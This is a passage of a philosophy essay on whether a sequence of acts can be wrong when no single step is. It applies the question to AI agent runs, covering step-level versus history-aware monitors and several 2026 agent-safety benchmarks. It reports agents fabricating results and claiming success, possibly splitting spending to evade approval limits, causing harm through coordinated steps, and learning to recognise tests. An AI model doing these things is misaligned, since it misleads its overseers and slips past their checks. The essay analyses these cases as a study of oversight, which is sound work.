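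- Where no other moral consideration points the other way, an option is permissible only if its consequences are the best available.
- If an option is permissible, so is anything you have to do in order to carry it out.
- The best option sometimes includes a step that would not have the best consequences, because of what you would do after taking it.

Portmore rejects the first claim as a test for individual steps and applies it only to "maximal" options. An option is maximal if it isn't part of any fuller option, or is part only of fuller options that are morally no different. Choosing to bake a pie isn't maximal, because you might bake a pumpkin pie or an apple pie, and then take it to a family dinner or throw it away. On his view, which he calls **maximalism**, we first decide which complete courses of action are permissible. A step is then permissible if, and because, it belongs to at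 least one of them.

Non-consequentialists can hold this view too. Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* describes the same problem for Kantians, who think an act is permissible if it follows a principle that could be a law for everyone. A course of action might have the feature that is supposed to make acts permissible, whatever that feature is, while one of its steps lacks it.

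Portmore's best example involves two drugs. Dr. Singh's patient has a condition that isn't fatal but will leave him in pain for the rest of his life if he gets neither drug. If she gives him both at the same moment, one with each hand, he will be cured. Either drug without the other will kill him at once. Dr. Singh has a grudge against him and is going to give him just one. So for each drug, if she gave it to him, she would withhold the other and he would die. She plainly ought to give him both, yet judging each injection separately by what would follow implies that she should give him neither. Each injection is permissible because giving both is permissible, and nothing about either injection by itself could explain this.

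This is the most direct case for saying that the wrongness of a step depends on the sequence it belongs to. But on this view, a step is wrong only if every available course of action that includes it is wrong. Someone may have a drink if they could then take a taxi home, even though they may not drink and drive. Similarly, the torturer's first turn would be permissible if he could permissibly make one turn and stop. A maximalist can therefore condemn the plan of going from 0 to 1,000 without condemning the first turn. The view also does little to show that the last turn is wrong, because by then the torturer has already made the other 999.

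### What can the agent secure now?

Under maximalism, what Procrastinate ought to do depends on what his options are. If "say yes, then write" is one of them, he ought to say yes. Possibilists think it is, because he could do each part when the time came. In *What Are Our Options?*, Portmore argues for a narrower account, on which an agent's options are the courses of action that he can secure now. Roughly, these are the ones he would carry out if he formed the right intentions today, had reasonable attitudes, and was capable of both. If the only way to make sure that you eat a healthy dinner is to convince yourself that pizza will kill you, you can't secure a healthy dinner, because that belief is unreasonable.

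The chance that a good result will follow by luck also isn't enough to justify a step. Portmore imagines a golfer who slices about half his shots whether he tries to or not. A demon will kill everyone if he tees off and slices the ball, and will give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing it. Teeing off without slicing would have the best result, but he can only choose to try, so he shouldn't tee off.

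Portmore then distinguishes two versions of Procrastinate. In one, a firm resolution today would get the professor to write the review, but he isn't going to make one. Saying yes and then writing the review is therefore among his options, and he ought to say yes and make the resolution. In the other version, he will put off the review whatever he resolves today. Portmore thinks this professor has no more control over his later self than Portmore has over whether the next US Congress will ban private gun ownership. His only options are to say yes and not write the review, which is worth −20, or to say no, which is worth 0, so he ought to say no.

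Schwarz treats a similar case in much the same way. A professor plays a computer game instead of making a phone call, and he has often decided to call later but never has. According to Schwarz, the professor shouldn't compare long-term plans such as playing now and calling in the afternoon, because he has no power to carry them out. He can only choose between calling now and playing now.

People can sometimes make a course of action securable by arranging a penalty. In another of Portmore's examples, whenever Procrastinate copies a certain colleague on an email accepting an invitation, he bets her $10,000 that he will do the job. He would write the review if he copied her, but he doesn't want to make the bet. Saying that he would never write the review would be a poor excuse, because he could change that with one email.

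This account handles both professors sensibly, but it doesn't fully escape the objection to actualism. If no resolution the murderer makes today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, then killing one today may be the best course he can secure. Portmore's view would then imply that he ought to kill one today, even though he could still refrain tomorrow. Critics such as Timmerman and Jean-Paul Vessel object to results of this kind. The view excuses someone for a vice if it is too strong for any resolution to overcome, but not if it is milder.

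Jacob Ross raises a related problem about time. In his example, Satanists are going to kidnap Sally, a woman of excellent character, and corrupt her. In five years she will be able to kill two people, one person or nobody. Nothing she intends today can ensure that she kills nobody, but the right intention can ensure that she kills only one. Portmore's view implies that she ought now to intend to kill one person in five years, but that when the day comes, she ought to kill nobody. Ross thinks a theory shouldn't require an act in advance and then forbid it when the time comes.

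Portmore's defenders can say that we should treat future acts we can't now control like the acts of other people. That makes sense when Sally is deciding what to do today, but not when we ask who will be responsible. If Sally kills someone when she could have refrained, she can't say that a stranger did it. Kahn has a different worry. For Portmore, whether something is an option depends on whether the agent can respond properly to her reasons. We can then ask whether responding properly was itself an option, and it isn't clear that we have made any progress.

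Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, prefer a family of views called hybridism. Timmerman describes a version with a separate practical "ought", which takes people's failings into account. On this view, it can be true that someone practically ought to do a wrong thing now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. This is more believable than saying that the murderer is simply right to kill one person today, but it means giving up on a single answer to what he ought to do.

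### Prediction, intention and prevention

The question is hard partly because a later step can matter in three ways. It may be an effect we can predict, part of a plan the agent already has, or something the agent could still prevent. Often all three are true of the same step, but not always.

Suppose a man is going on holiday and asks a neighbour to take his spare key and water his plants. Taking the key harms nobody. Consider three neighbours who might take it:

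- **Ann** means only to water the plants. But she gambles, and she will steal from the house to pay her debts whatever she resolves today.
- **Ben** takes the key because he plans to rob the house. He doesn't know that the owner's sister is about to move in, which will make him give up the plan before he does anything.
- **Cara** also means well and, as things stand, would also end up stealing. But she could ask a friend to hold the key and come with her to the house. If she decided to do this today, she would keep to it and steal nothing.

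| Way of judging the step | Ann takes the key | Ben takes the key | Cara takes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what will in fact follow | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| By the plan behind it | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| By what the person can still secure | Wrong | Not wrong, but he must drop the plan | Not wrong, but she must involve her friend |

Ann should refuse the key, because for someone in her position a future theft is a risk like any other. Her good intentions don't help the owner, and it makes no difference to him whether she steals from him or her brother finds the key in her drawer and does it.

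Ben is the hardest case for anyone who judges steps only by their effects, because taking the key leads to nothing bad. The step would seem wrong even if he expected to fail, so its wrongness doesn't seem to depend on his having good reason to expect harm. A more natural explanation is that he has already begun a burglary. Andreou's point about baking a cake is more convincing here than it was for the self-torturer, who never meant to end up in agony. Ben's plan determines what he is doing when he takes the key, whether or not he takes the later steps.

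The same is true of a torturer who arrives in the morning intending to put his victim in agony by the evening. Each turn carries out that plan, even if no single turn makes the victim feel any worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to a torturer who has no plan and keeps deciding to make one more turn.

A maximalist would judge Ben slightly differently. Portmore counts forming an intention as something a person does, even though we usually can't do it at will. He supports this with a case adapted from Johan Gustafsson. Two people agree to play a game with two boxes. One box visibly contains $1,000, and the other might contain anything, including a debt of a million dollars. The players later learn that the mystery box holds $1,000,001, unless the player already intended to take both boxes when agreeing to play, in which case it holds $1. Both players take both boxes. The one who waited for the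 information gets $1,001,001, while the one who recklessly decided at the start gets $1,001. They took the same outward steps, but the second player went wrong as soon as she formed her intention.

On this view, "take the key while planning a robbery" is wrong, but "take the key" is not, because Ben could take it and water the plants. This view, though it may sound too lenient, has an advantage if he has promised to look after the plants. If his plan made it wrong to take the key at all, he would have a duty to refuse it, and his bad intention would have released him from his promise. It seems better to say that he should take the key and drop the plan.

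Cara shouldn't refuse the key on the ground that she is bound to steal. That prediction is true only because she hasn't yet asked her friend for help, and whether she asks is still up to her. But the owner can't make that decision for her. If he knows that she would steal and has no way to get her friend involved, he shouldn't give her the key, even though she could accept it without doing anything wrong.

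## Can an AI agent's run be wrong when every step passes inspection?

An AI agent's supervisor is in a similar position to the owner of the house, who could decide whether to hand over the key but not what happened afterwards. Suppose an office agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company. The agent has permission to read files, write summaries and send email, but by doing all three it has leaked confidential information. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use this example in *SafetyDrift* to argue that a run can be unsafe even when no single step is.

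Whether they are right depends partly on what it means for a run to be "unsafe". Researchers used two definitions in 2026, and under one of them the puzzle cannot arise.

### Two definitions of an unsafe run

*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about models that check the behaviour of agents, states the first definition as a formula. For a run with steps t₁ to tₙ:

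The run is unsafe if and only if Unsafe(tᵢ) is true for at least one i.

A step here is an action and what the agent observes as a result. The laboratory wanted to improve on older filters that looked only at an agent's final reply, which can be harmless even if the agent deleted a database along the way. It labelled the 500 runs in its test set by the same rule. If an agent comes across a malicious instruction and ignores it, the run counts as safe.

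Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) judge runs the same way in *HINTBench*. They check whether the user authorised each action, whether the agent's tools could perform it, whether the agent had evidence for its factual claims, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether it kept track of what it had already done. They count the whole run as unsafe if any step fails any of these checks.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues use the second definition in *Compositional Policy Violations* (September 2026). They describe runs in which every step does its job correctly and satisfies the policy applied to it, but the run as a whole breaks a policy, so under this definition the fault can lie solely in how the steps combine.

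The first definition is another form of agglomeration, because it counts a run as safe whenever no step is unsafe, however bad the result. If we defined wrongness this way, it would be contradictory to say that the torturer's day was wrong but none of his turns was. The definition is reasonable for training a model to spot bad steps, but it can't be used to show that every bad run contains one.

The definition also counts a run as unsafe when a later step undoes the harm of an earlier one. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and then restores it from a backup, the run is unsafe because the deletion was. A tester may want that result, since next time there may be no backup. But the same reasoning implied that Mary must not turn two dials that together reduced both prisoners' pain.

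The formula doesn't specify how much a step's description should include. The last step of the leak looks safe if we describe it as "sends an email", but it is plainly unsafe if we describe it as "sends a summary of a confidential file to an outsider", and then the run is unsafe on the first definition too. This is Chappell's reply about fully described acts, and it works very well here. Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read and the most powerful tool it has used, so it can identify the step at which the leak happens.

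A step may pass inspection only because the inspector knows too little, so we should also ask whether some step is wrong once we describe it fully, and whether identifying that step helps us understand or prevent what went wrong. Kurady and colleagues' examples are useful because the answers differ from case to case. The examples are invented, and the paper proposes a system for detecting such violations but reports no tests of it.

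### Three purchases of $90

A company lets an AI agent buy office supplies. The agent may not spend more than $100 on any purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. One day it makes three purchases of $90 each. Every purchase is below the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

Here one of the steps is wrong when it is described in full. The third purchase takes the day's spending from $180 to $270, just as eating the second slice of cake leaves your brother with none. Knowing this is useful because a monitor that keeps a running total can refuse the third purchase.

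It is less useful as an explanation. The third purchase cost no more than the others, and if the agent had bought the same things in a different order, a different purchase would have broken the limit. The company might also have preferred to do without one of the earlier items. If the agent knew in the morning that it would buy all three, it should have asked for approval or dropped one from the list. A maximalist could say this without condemning the first purchase, because some permissible ways of spending the day also include it.

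Kurady and colleagues compare the case to a US law against structuring, which means splitting up a large sum of cash so that the bank won't have to report it. The comparison only partly fits, because the law applies to people who split the money in order to avoid the report. Even their first deposit can be part of an offence, much as Ben had already begun a burglary when he took the key. The purchasing agent may not have been trying to avoid anything and may just have needed three things that cost $90.

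Agents break cumulative limits in laboratory tests. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on the total information it could disclose. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action had passed its own check. Adding a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures stopped all the violations and didn't block any of the harmless runs used for comparison.

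The successful guard still allowed or refused one action at a time. It did better because it took into account what the agent had already disclosed. For limits of this kind, supervisors can still judge each step separately, as long as they consider the earlier steps when they do.

### A check that comes too early

Kurady and colleagues take most of their other examples from commercial insurance. In one, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager before offering a price. An agent reads a document showing losses of $210,000, and a check correctly shows that the account doesn't need a referral. Another document then adds a loss of $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the system sends the customer a quote without repeating the check.

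The wrong step was sending the quote without a referral after the losses had passed $250,000. No check in the example applies to the quote itself, so it's more accurate to say that every check passes than that every step does. This suggests checking the total again just before sending the quote.

Kurady and colleagues object that such a check would apply to the whole run rather than a single step, because it would have to use a total built up over several steps and apply a rule that belongs to another part of the system. They add that a system may have limits on several quantities that become final at different times, and then there may be no single point at which to check them all.

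These are good reasons to keep a complete record of the run. But they concern what a checker needs to know, and they don't show that sending the quote was innocent. We can use the history of a run to judge a step without concluding that only the run can be wrong.

### Which component let the case through?

The next example is harder. An insurer's policy is that a case with three or more significant exceptions to its guidelines must go to a more senior reviewer. The system initially finds four:

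1. a certificate has expired,
2. the records disagree about the address of the property,
3. a past loss hasn't been classified, and
4. two documents give different figures for the floor area.

One component classifies the address problem as two versions of the same address and removes it from the list. Another matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate. A third classifies the difference in floor area as too small to matter. The component that sends cases to reviewers now receives one exception, and it doesn't send the case for review.

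This is a violation only if the removals are questionable. If the address problem and the duplicate were simple errors with one correct answer, there were never more than two real exceptions, and the case didn't need a senior reviewer. Kurady and colleagues accept that correcting an error is different from making a judgment call, and they intend the removals to be judgment calls. So we should assume that a reasonable person could have decided each of them the other way, and that no component had authority to decide whether the case needed review.

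Each removal by itself would have left three exceptions, which is enough to require review. The component that takes the case below three is simply the one that runs second. In a simpler version with only two components, one merges records and the other reclassifies exceptions:

| Order | After the first component | After the second component | Which one crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, then reclassify | 3 exceptions | 2 exceptions | The one that reclassifies |
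| Reclassify, then merge | 3 exceptions | 2 exceptions | The one that merges |

The components, the evidence and the outcome are the same in both rows. Kurady and colleagues call this the "no-culprit property" because the component we would blame depends on the order in which the components happen to run.

We can still describe one step as "reduces the number of exceptions from three to two", but calling it wrong is much less informative than calling the third $90 purchase wrong. The purchasing agent made all three purchases and could have kept a total. Here, the second component to run may have no access to what the first one did, and its decision may be no more questionable than the first one's. If we repaired only the second component, the others could still let the same case through.

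A further problem in the version with three components is that none of the three removals made a difference, given the other two. If any one component had left its exception on the list, two exceptions would have remained, and the case would still have escaped review. This is overdetermination, as with the two gunmen, except that no single removal would have been enough on its own.

We might instead choose the step that sent the case past review. There, the system let through a case that had originally had four exceptions, without asking a senior reviewer whether it was right to remove three of them. This step is the best place for a repair, and Kurady and colleagues recommend that the component that sends cases to reviewers trace its count back to the original evidence. But the step isn't clearly wrong. It is odd to blame the component for the result, because it correctly applied its rule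 to the number it received and hadn't been given the evidence behind that number.

### Summaries of summaries

In the last example, a customer's documents contain five facts that an underwriter, who decides whether the insurer should accept a risk, ought to know. They include pending litigation and a past loss of $180,000 that is still under investigation. One agent summarises the documents, another condenses the summary, and a third prepares a short file for the underwriter. One of them keeps the loss but drops the words "under investigation". The underwriter sees only one of the five facts and accepts an account that the original documents gave good reason to refer.

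Each summary is faithful to the one before it. In the paper's invented figures, the three summaries change the file's meaning by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within the permitted tolerance. The final file differs from the original documents by 0.19, which is enough to reverse the decision.

The underwriter's approval is wrong given all the facts, but the underwriter had no reason to think so. By identifying that step, we learn when the insurer committed itself to a bad decision, but little about why.

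Of the examples, this is closest to the torturer of the Bad Old Days. It may be unclear which summary left out too much, and perhaps none did compared with the one before. Someone who agrees with Parfit about imperceptible harms could say that every summary did a little damage and passed inspection only because that damage was within the tolerance. An inspector who allows a little damage at each step can't assume that the total will also be small.

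The obvious remedy is to keep the original documents and compare the final decision with them, but Kurady and colleagues admit that this could cost nearly as much as making the decision without automation.

### What an inspector needs to know

Even the complete list of an agent's actions sometimes doesn't fully describe a step. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study actions that look fine because the facts that make them wrong are hidden from the agent. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to read a document meant for a business partner, read an internal report, and then send the partner a summary of both. Nothing in the report indicates that it is confidential. Sending the summary breaks the company's rules, but the agent can't tell from what it has seen.

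Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 cases with a hidden violation and 60 similar cases without one. Depending on the model, the agent broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong also built a guard with access to the company's records about people and documents. Before each outgoing action, the guard checks what the action would change and whether the result would break a rule. It classified about 93 per cent of the runs correctly, compared with 69 per cent for a filter that checked only the content. The guard had unusually good information because Wu and Gong wrote the records for the test. Even so, the result supports the idea that many seemingly innocent steps are wrong when we consider enough facts about them.

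Dhodapkar and Pishori's results point the same way, though less clearly. They ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and used 72 of the runs to compare different monitors. An AI judge that saw one step at a time caught 53 per cent of the violations, while their monitor, which tracked the history of the run, caught 95 per cent and raised fewer false alarms. But the monitor classified steps using much the same rules that determined which runs counted as violations. These rules couldn't detect whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts of an email, so a careful summary could count as a leak. All 100 runs involving research and communication counted as violations, which suggests that the rules were too strict. The comparison therefore probably makes the monitor look better than it is.

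It is hard to say how often harm comes from a combination of steps. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 programming tasks in realistic project folders and judged each run by the agent's actions and the final state of the project. On average, about 74 per cent of the runs were harmful, excluding those in which the model couldn't do the task or refused it unnecessarily. In 21 per cent of the runs, the harm arose through several coordinated steps. The figure was 5.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

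These figures show that agents can cause harm through several steps even when nobody asks them to, but not how often every step was permissible. Hu and colleagues relied partly on an AI judge to spot harm that built up over steps that looked harmless by themselves, but a step can look harmless and still be wrong in context. In most of the harmful runs, the harm had a simpler source. In one task, for example, the agent could free up disk space by moving one project's old files or by using a faster tool that deleted a cache shared with other projects, and choosing the faster tool was a single bad step.

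### Faulty steps that are hard to find

HINTBench shows what can happen when a bad run does contain a faulty step. Wang and colleagues collected 596 runs, averaging 24 steps each. There were no attackers, the users made innocent requests, and the tools worked as described, so anything that went wrong was due to the agent. In one run, the agent looks up the addresses of several hotels. One lookup fails, but the agent invents an address and tells the user that it found them all.

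Most of the runs were synthetic. To make a bad run, Wang and colleagues started with a safe one, inserted between one and three faults, and rewrote the rest to fit. Three people reviewed each candidate, and the researchers kept only those all three accepted. The final set has 430 bad runs with 978 faulty steps in total. It includes 60 good and bad runs reconstructed from audits of real office agents, but the main scores come from the synthetic runs.

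The researchers asked AI models to detect the bad runs, find the faulty steps and name each fault's type. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 using F1, which combines the share of real faults a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tell bad runs from good ones | 80.34 | 91.04 |
| Find the faulty steps, whatever their type | 58.18 | 89.63 |
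| Find them and choose among 5 types | 45.88 | 81.62 |
| Find them and choose among 12 types | 36.07 | 73.20 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the models at detecting bad runs, but its score fell from 80.34 to 36.07 on the strictest test. It often detected that something had gone wrong without identifying the error or where it occurred.

The models scored low because they had difficulty finding the faulty steps, which Wang and colleagues had inserted into the runs themselves. People found those steps almost as well as they detected the bad runs. The low scores are therefore not evidence that the fault often lies in the whole run rather than in any step.

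The drop from 80 to 36 also exaggerates the difficulty of finding a step, because much of the drop comes from naming the type of fault. When one step had several faults, the researchers accepted only one main type, so a reasonable answer could still count as wrong. But they were lenient about location, and counted a step as found if the model's answer was within three steps of it.

In another test, Wang and colleagues cut off each bad run right after its first faulty action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 40 per cent of these shortened runs as unsafe, compared with 87.5 per cent of the complete ones. This is partly because many of the complete runs contained further faults. But later steps can also reveal an earlier mistake, for instance when an agent relies on a fact it invented. The earlier step was already wrong when the agent took it, and the later steps only make that easier for an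 inspector to see.

A supervisor who checks every step as it happens can still intervene, but will miss faults that only become obvious later. Reading only complete runs may reveal more faults, but too late to prevent them. Even a complete and accurate record of one run isn't always enough to reveal a violation. Pandey and colleagues proved that some violations appear only when someone compares separate runs that are each compliant on their own.

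### What does a verdict on a run mean?

The torturer is a moral agent, meaning someone who can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. It is much less clear that an AI agent is one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two views. One is that an AI system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough. The other is that current systems can't be, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentions or the ability to act for reasons.

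*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) agrees with the sceptics, arguing that blame and punishment do not work reliably on a system whose owners can erase its memory or change how it responds to incentives. It also discusses the view of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders that an artificial agent can be accountable for its actions without being responsible for them.

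People can mean at least three different things when they ask whether an agent's run was wrong, so the question may still be worth asking even if the sceptics are right.

**The conduct was bad.** We can compare what the agent did with a standard without asking what went on inside it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, recommend that the law do this. Courts already ask whether a driver was as careful as a reasonable person would have been, whatever the driver was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would hold AI programs to similar standards and, where a law requires an intention, presume that a program intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise think the law can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without recognising the agent as a person.

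On this reading, we can say that the $270 day broke the company's rule without blaming any one purchase. That makes the second definition of an unsafe run easier to accept. The torturer's case was puzzling partly because he could ask which turn he should have refused. An auditor who only wants to know whether a run met a standard doesn't have to answer that question, but the agent does, and so does any guard that has to stop it in time.

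The standard for judging a run has to exist before the run starts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns against using a bad outcome to show that a system was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what its developers or users intended. A system may cause harm by accident while doing what they intended, or depart from their intentions and happen to cause none. If the company had never set a daily limit, it couldn't call the third purchase a violation just because it regretted the bill.

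**The system has a bad disposition.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. On this reading, a run is evidence about what the system would do on other occasions. If an agent tried to leak a file and failed only because the network was down, the run would be harmless but still evidence of a serious problem. Harm that depended on an unlikely coincidence would be only weak evidence about the system.

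One run is usually weak evidence of how an agent tends to behave. Three purchases of $90 might mean that the agent splits its spending to avoid asking for approval, or that the office needed three things. We could learn more by raising the approval limit to $300 and seeing whether the agent then combined its purchases. Repeating the task also helps. In Pandey and colleagues' calendar task, an agent running on a different model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the disclosure limit in 60 runs, so the first agent's 22 violations are evidence about that system, not just about the task.

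But even many runs may leave an agent's disposition uncertain. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that different dispositions can produce the same behaviour in a given set of tests. An agent might respect a limit because it gives weight to what the company wants, or because it has learned to recognise tests. The paper proposes temporarily disturbing a system's behaviour, then checking whether that behaviour recovers in new situations without the original prompts or rewards. Comparing the system with one that had learned the same behaviour by a different route would help to show what the recovery meant. If a system keeps causing harm, however, the paper doesn't accept uncertainty about its disposition or claims about its good character as an excuse.

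**The people behind it did something wrong.** Ayres and Balkin think the responsible parties are always human beings and the organisations they run. People can be at fault for designing or training a program carelessly, using it without proper supervision, or offering it to others when they should have known it was dangerous. In the purchasing example, the company had a daily limit but checked only single purchases. The insurer allowed three components to remove exceptions and assigned nobody to review all the removals together.

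The no-culprit property may make it arbitrary to blame the component that ran second, but we can still reasonably ask who connected the components that way and whether they should have foreseen the result. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human agent with an AI agent shouldn't reduce the care people owe others. One employee handling the whole insurance case would have known that it started with four exceptions and that three had disappeared. If the insurer divides that employee's work among several programs, it has to make sure that a person or program still detects such losses.

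## Who is responsible when harm passes through many hands, human or artificial?

The person who connected the insurer's components may have followed a design that a manager approved and used software that somebody else bought. If a bad case gets through, each can truthfully say that others had a part in it. Deciding whether any of them acted wrongly won't settle who is to blame for the result or who should have to answer for it.

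*Being implicated*, a paper about guilt and indignation, describes a case where someone acts wrongly but isn't to blame for the harm. A large group of people pour paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has told them it isn't toxic. Adam pours in the same solvent, knowing it is toxic. The fish die. Adam's small amount would have been harmless by itself, and the others poured in enough to kill the fish many times over. According to the paper, it is fitting to be indignant with Adam for his recklessness but not for the death of the fish. If all the others had also known the solvent was toxic, it would be fitting to blame him for the fish as well. Whether Adam is to blame for the result therefore depends partly on what other people knew.

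People may also have to answer for a harm that wasn't their fault. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) uses "responsibility" to mean contributing to an outcome and "accountability" to mean having to explain it or face sanctions. A boat club might have to pay for new fish even if nobody on its committee had touched the solvent.

### Officials and their excuses

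Thompson had named the problem of many hands much earlier, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, which makes it hard to say that any of them is morally responsible for the outcome. The usual answers were to blame whoever was in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and proposed judging officials by what they personally did.

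In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson again argues that officials are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official can therefore deny being a cause, plead ignorance or claim to have had no choice. Thompson thinks these excuses are usually weaker than they sound.

People can deny being a cause by saying, like George the chemist, that somebody else would have done it anyway. This is often true in large organisations, where one employee can easily replace another. But every possible replacement has the same excuse, so accepting it would leave nobody responsible. Even if it is permissible for George to take the job, it would be odd to deny that he made the weapons.

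Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome without any other act that was enough to produce it. This works for the two gunmen, since each man's shot would have been necessary if the other hadn't fired. It works less well for the torturers, because if a single turn never makes a difference, no turn is necessary for the agony, however many others we remove.

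Ignorance is a poor excuse for an executive who should have foreseen the harm. He may not have known which safety check a drilling crew would skip, but he should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly are likely to skip some. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unpleasant, and they are still responsible for choosing among them.

Being specific about the outcome also helps. In 2010 a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and eventually releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Perhaps no individual is responsible for all the environmental damage, but it is easier to find people responsible for failing to take the usual precautions. Thompson admits that even after we give each person a fair share of the blame, the total may seem far too small for the disaster.

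### Computers add more hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describe four levels at which she found many hands:

1. Companies produce most software, and usually no one person makes all the decisions about it.
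2. Different groups of engineers write different parts, and they often include code from outside the company.
3. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
4. The program may control a machine, and it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products but refuse liability for them. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but doesn't intend anything.

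Machine learning involves still more people. One team may choose the data, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it once customers are using it. The teams may also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. Suppose a bank adapts such a model to assess loan applications, and the model treats some applicants unfairly. The fault might lie in the original data, in the bank's decision to use a general model for this job, or in the developer's failure to explain what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues think engineers can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms, so the number of people involved doesn't by itself excuse anyone.

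### Can a group be responsible when none of its members is?

Thompson saw the problem mainly as how to find the responsible people among many contributors. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and several colleagues define it more narrowly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but can't reasonably hold any individual responsible.

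A group can seem to meet the usual conditions for responsibility even when no member does, because its members know different things. Suppose one engineer at a chemical company knows that a valve sticks in cold weather, and another knows that the plant will run through the winter. Neither has any reason to consult the other, and in January the valve sticks and injures someone. Both engineers contributed to the accident, but neither knew enough to foresee it. Together the company's employees did know enough, and the company could have replaced the valve, so the company seems to meet the conditions of knowledge, control and contribution.

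A group can also reach a decision that none of its members supports. The philosopher Philip Pettit used the name "the problem of no hands" for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but no member is. In one hypothetical example, three directors will sell a chemical only if it is safe to handle, store and throw away. They vote on each point separately.

| | Safe to handle? | Safe to store? | Safe to throw away? | Should the company sell it? |
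|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the board's rule |

The company sells the chemical, although all three directors think it shouldn't. If the chemical poisons someone, each director can say they thought the sale was a mistake.

But that would let the directors off too easily. They agreed to vote point by point, could see where the votes were leading, and could each have asked for a vote on the sale itself. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that conclusions like Pettit's are too quick and result mainly from a problem of method. The two engineers have a better excuse, but a manager may still have been at fault for not making sure somebody read both reports.

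Whether there is a gap also depends on what we mean by responsibility. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish five senses. People can be accountable for something that has happened, blameworthy for it, or liable to pay for it. They can also have an obligation to bring something about, or the virtue of willingly taking on such obligations. Perhaps neither engineer is to blame for the accident. The safety manager might still have to explain it, the company might have to pay for it, and someone should now have the job of comparing the reports.

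Thompson accepts fining the company as well, but he objects to holding only the company responsible, because we would then have to treat all its members as equally guilty or excuse them all. Individual employees would also suffer many of the consequences and have to make any changes.

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for how an organisation works. These overseers would look for faults in its structure and either fix them or recommend fixes. If they failed, we would know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many other people had contributed to it. Overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements can conflict because people often learn how a place really works from friends inside it. Thompson also recognises the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having so many involved.

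Overseers need to know what individuals did, even if nobody wants to punish them. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that naming bad actors would have torn the commission apart. The commission reported that information "was not shared" but didn't name who had failed to share it. Thompson objects that we can't redesign a job unless we know what the person doing it decided and what alternatives they had.

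### Organising and holding back

Thompson's overseers are little help when the people who cause a harm, such as commuters who drive to work, don't belong to any organisation. Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that individuals have two kinds of duty in such cases.

One duty is to help create or maintain an institution that can prevent the harm. This might mean joining a political party, petitioning a government or starting a new organisation. Governments have some advantages over people who act alone. They can assign people different tasks and share the burden fairly, and people are more willing to do their part when they expect others to do the same.

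Because setting up an institution may take too long, Kahn adds a duty of restraint when serious harm is close but still avoidable. She bases this duty on Nefsky's account of helping without making a difference and compares it with Parfit's test of the smallest group that could have prevented the harm.

In her example, three chemicals are harmless on their own but react in a lake to make a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty release the second and forty release the third. Any amount of each is enough. Under Parfit's test, only the twenty who release the first chemical act wrongly, although the other seventy do much the same thing. The test also gives the six victims little protection, because the gas still forms if one of the twenty disobeys. Under Kahn's duty, all ninety must hold back, so the victims survive if everyone in any one of the three groups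 complies.

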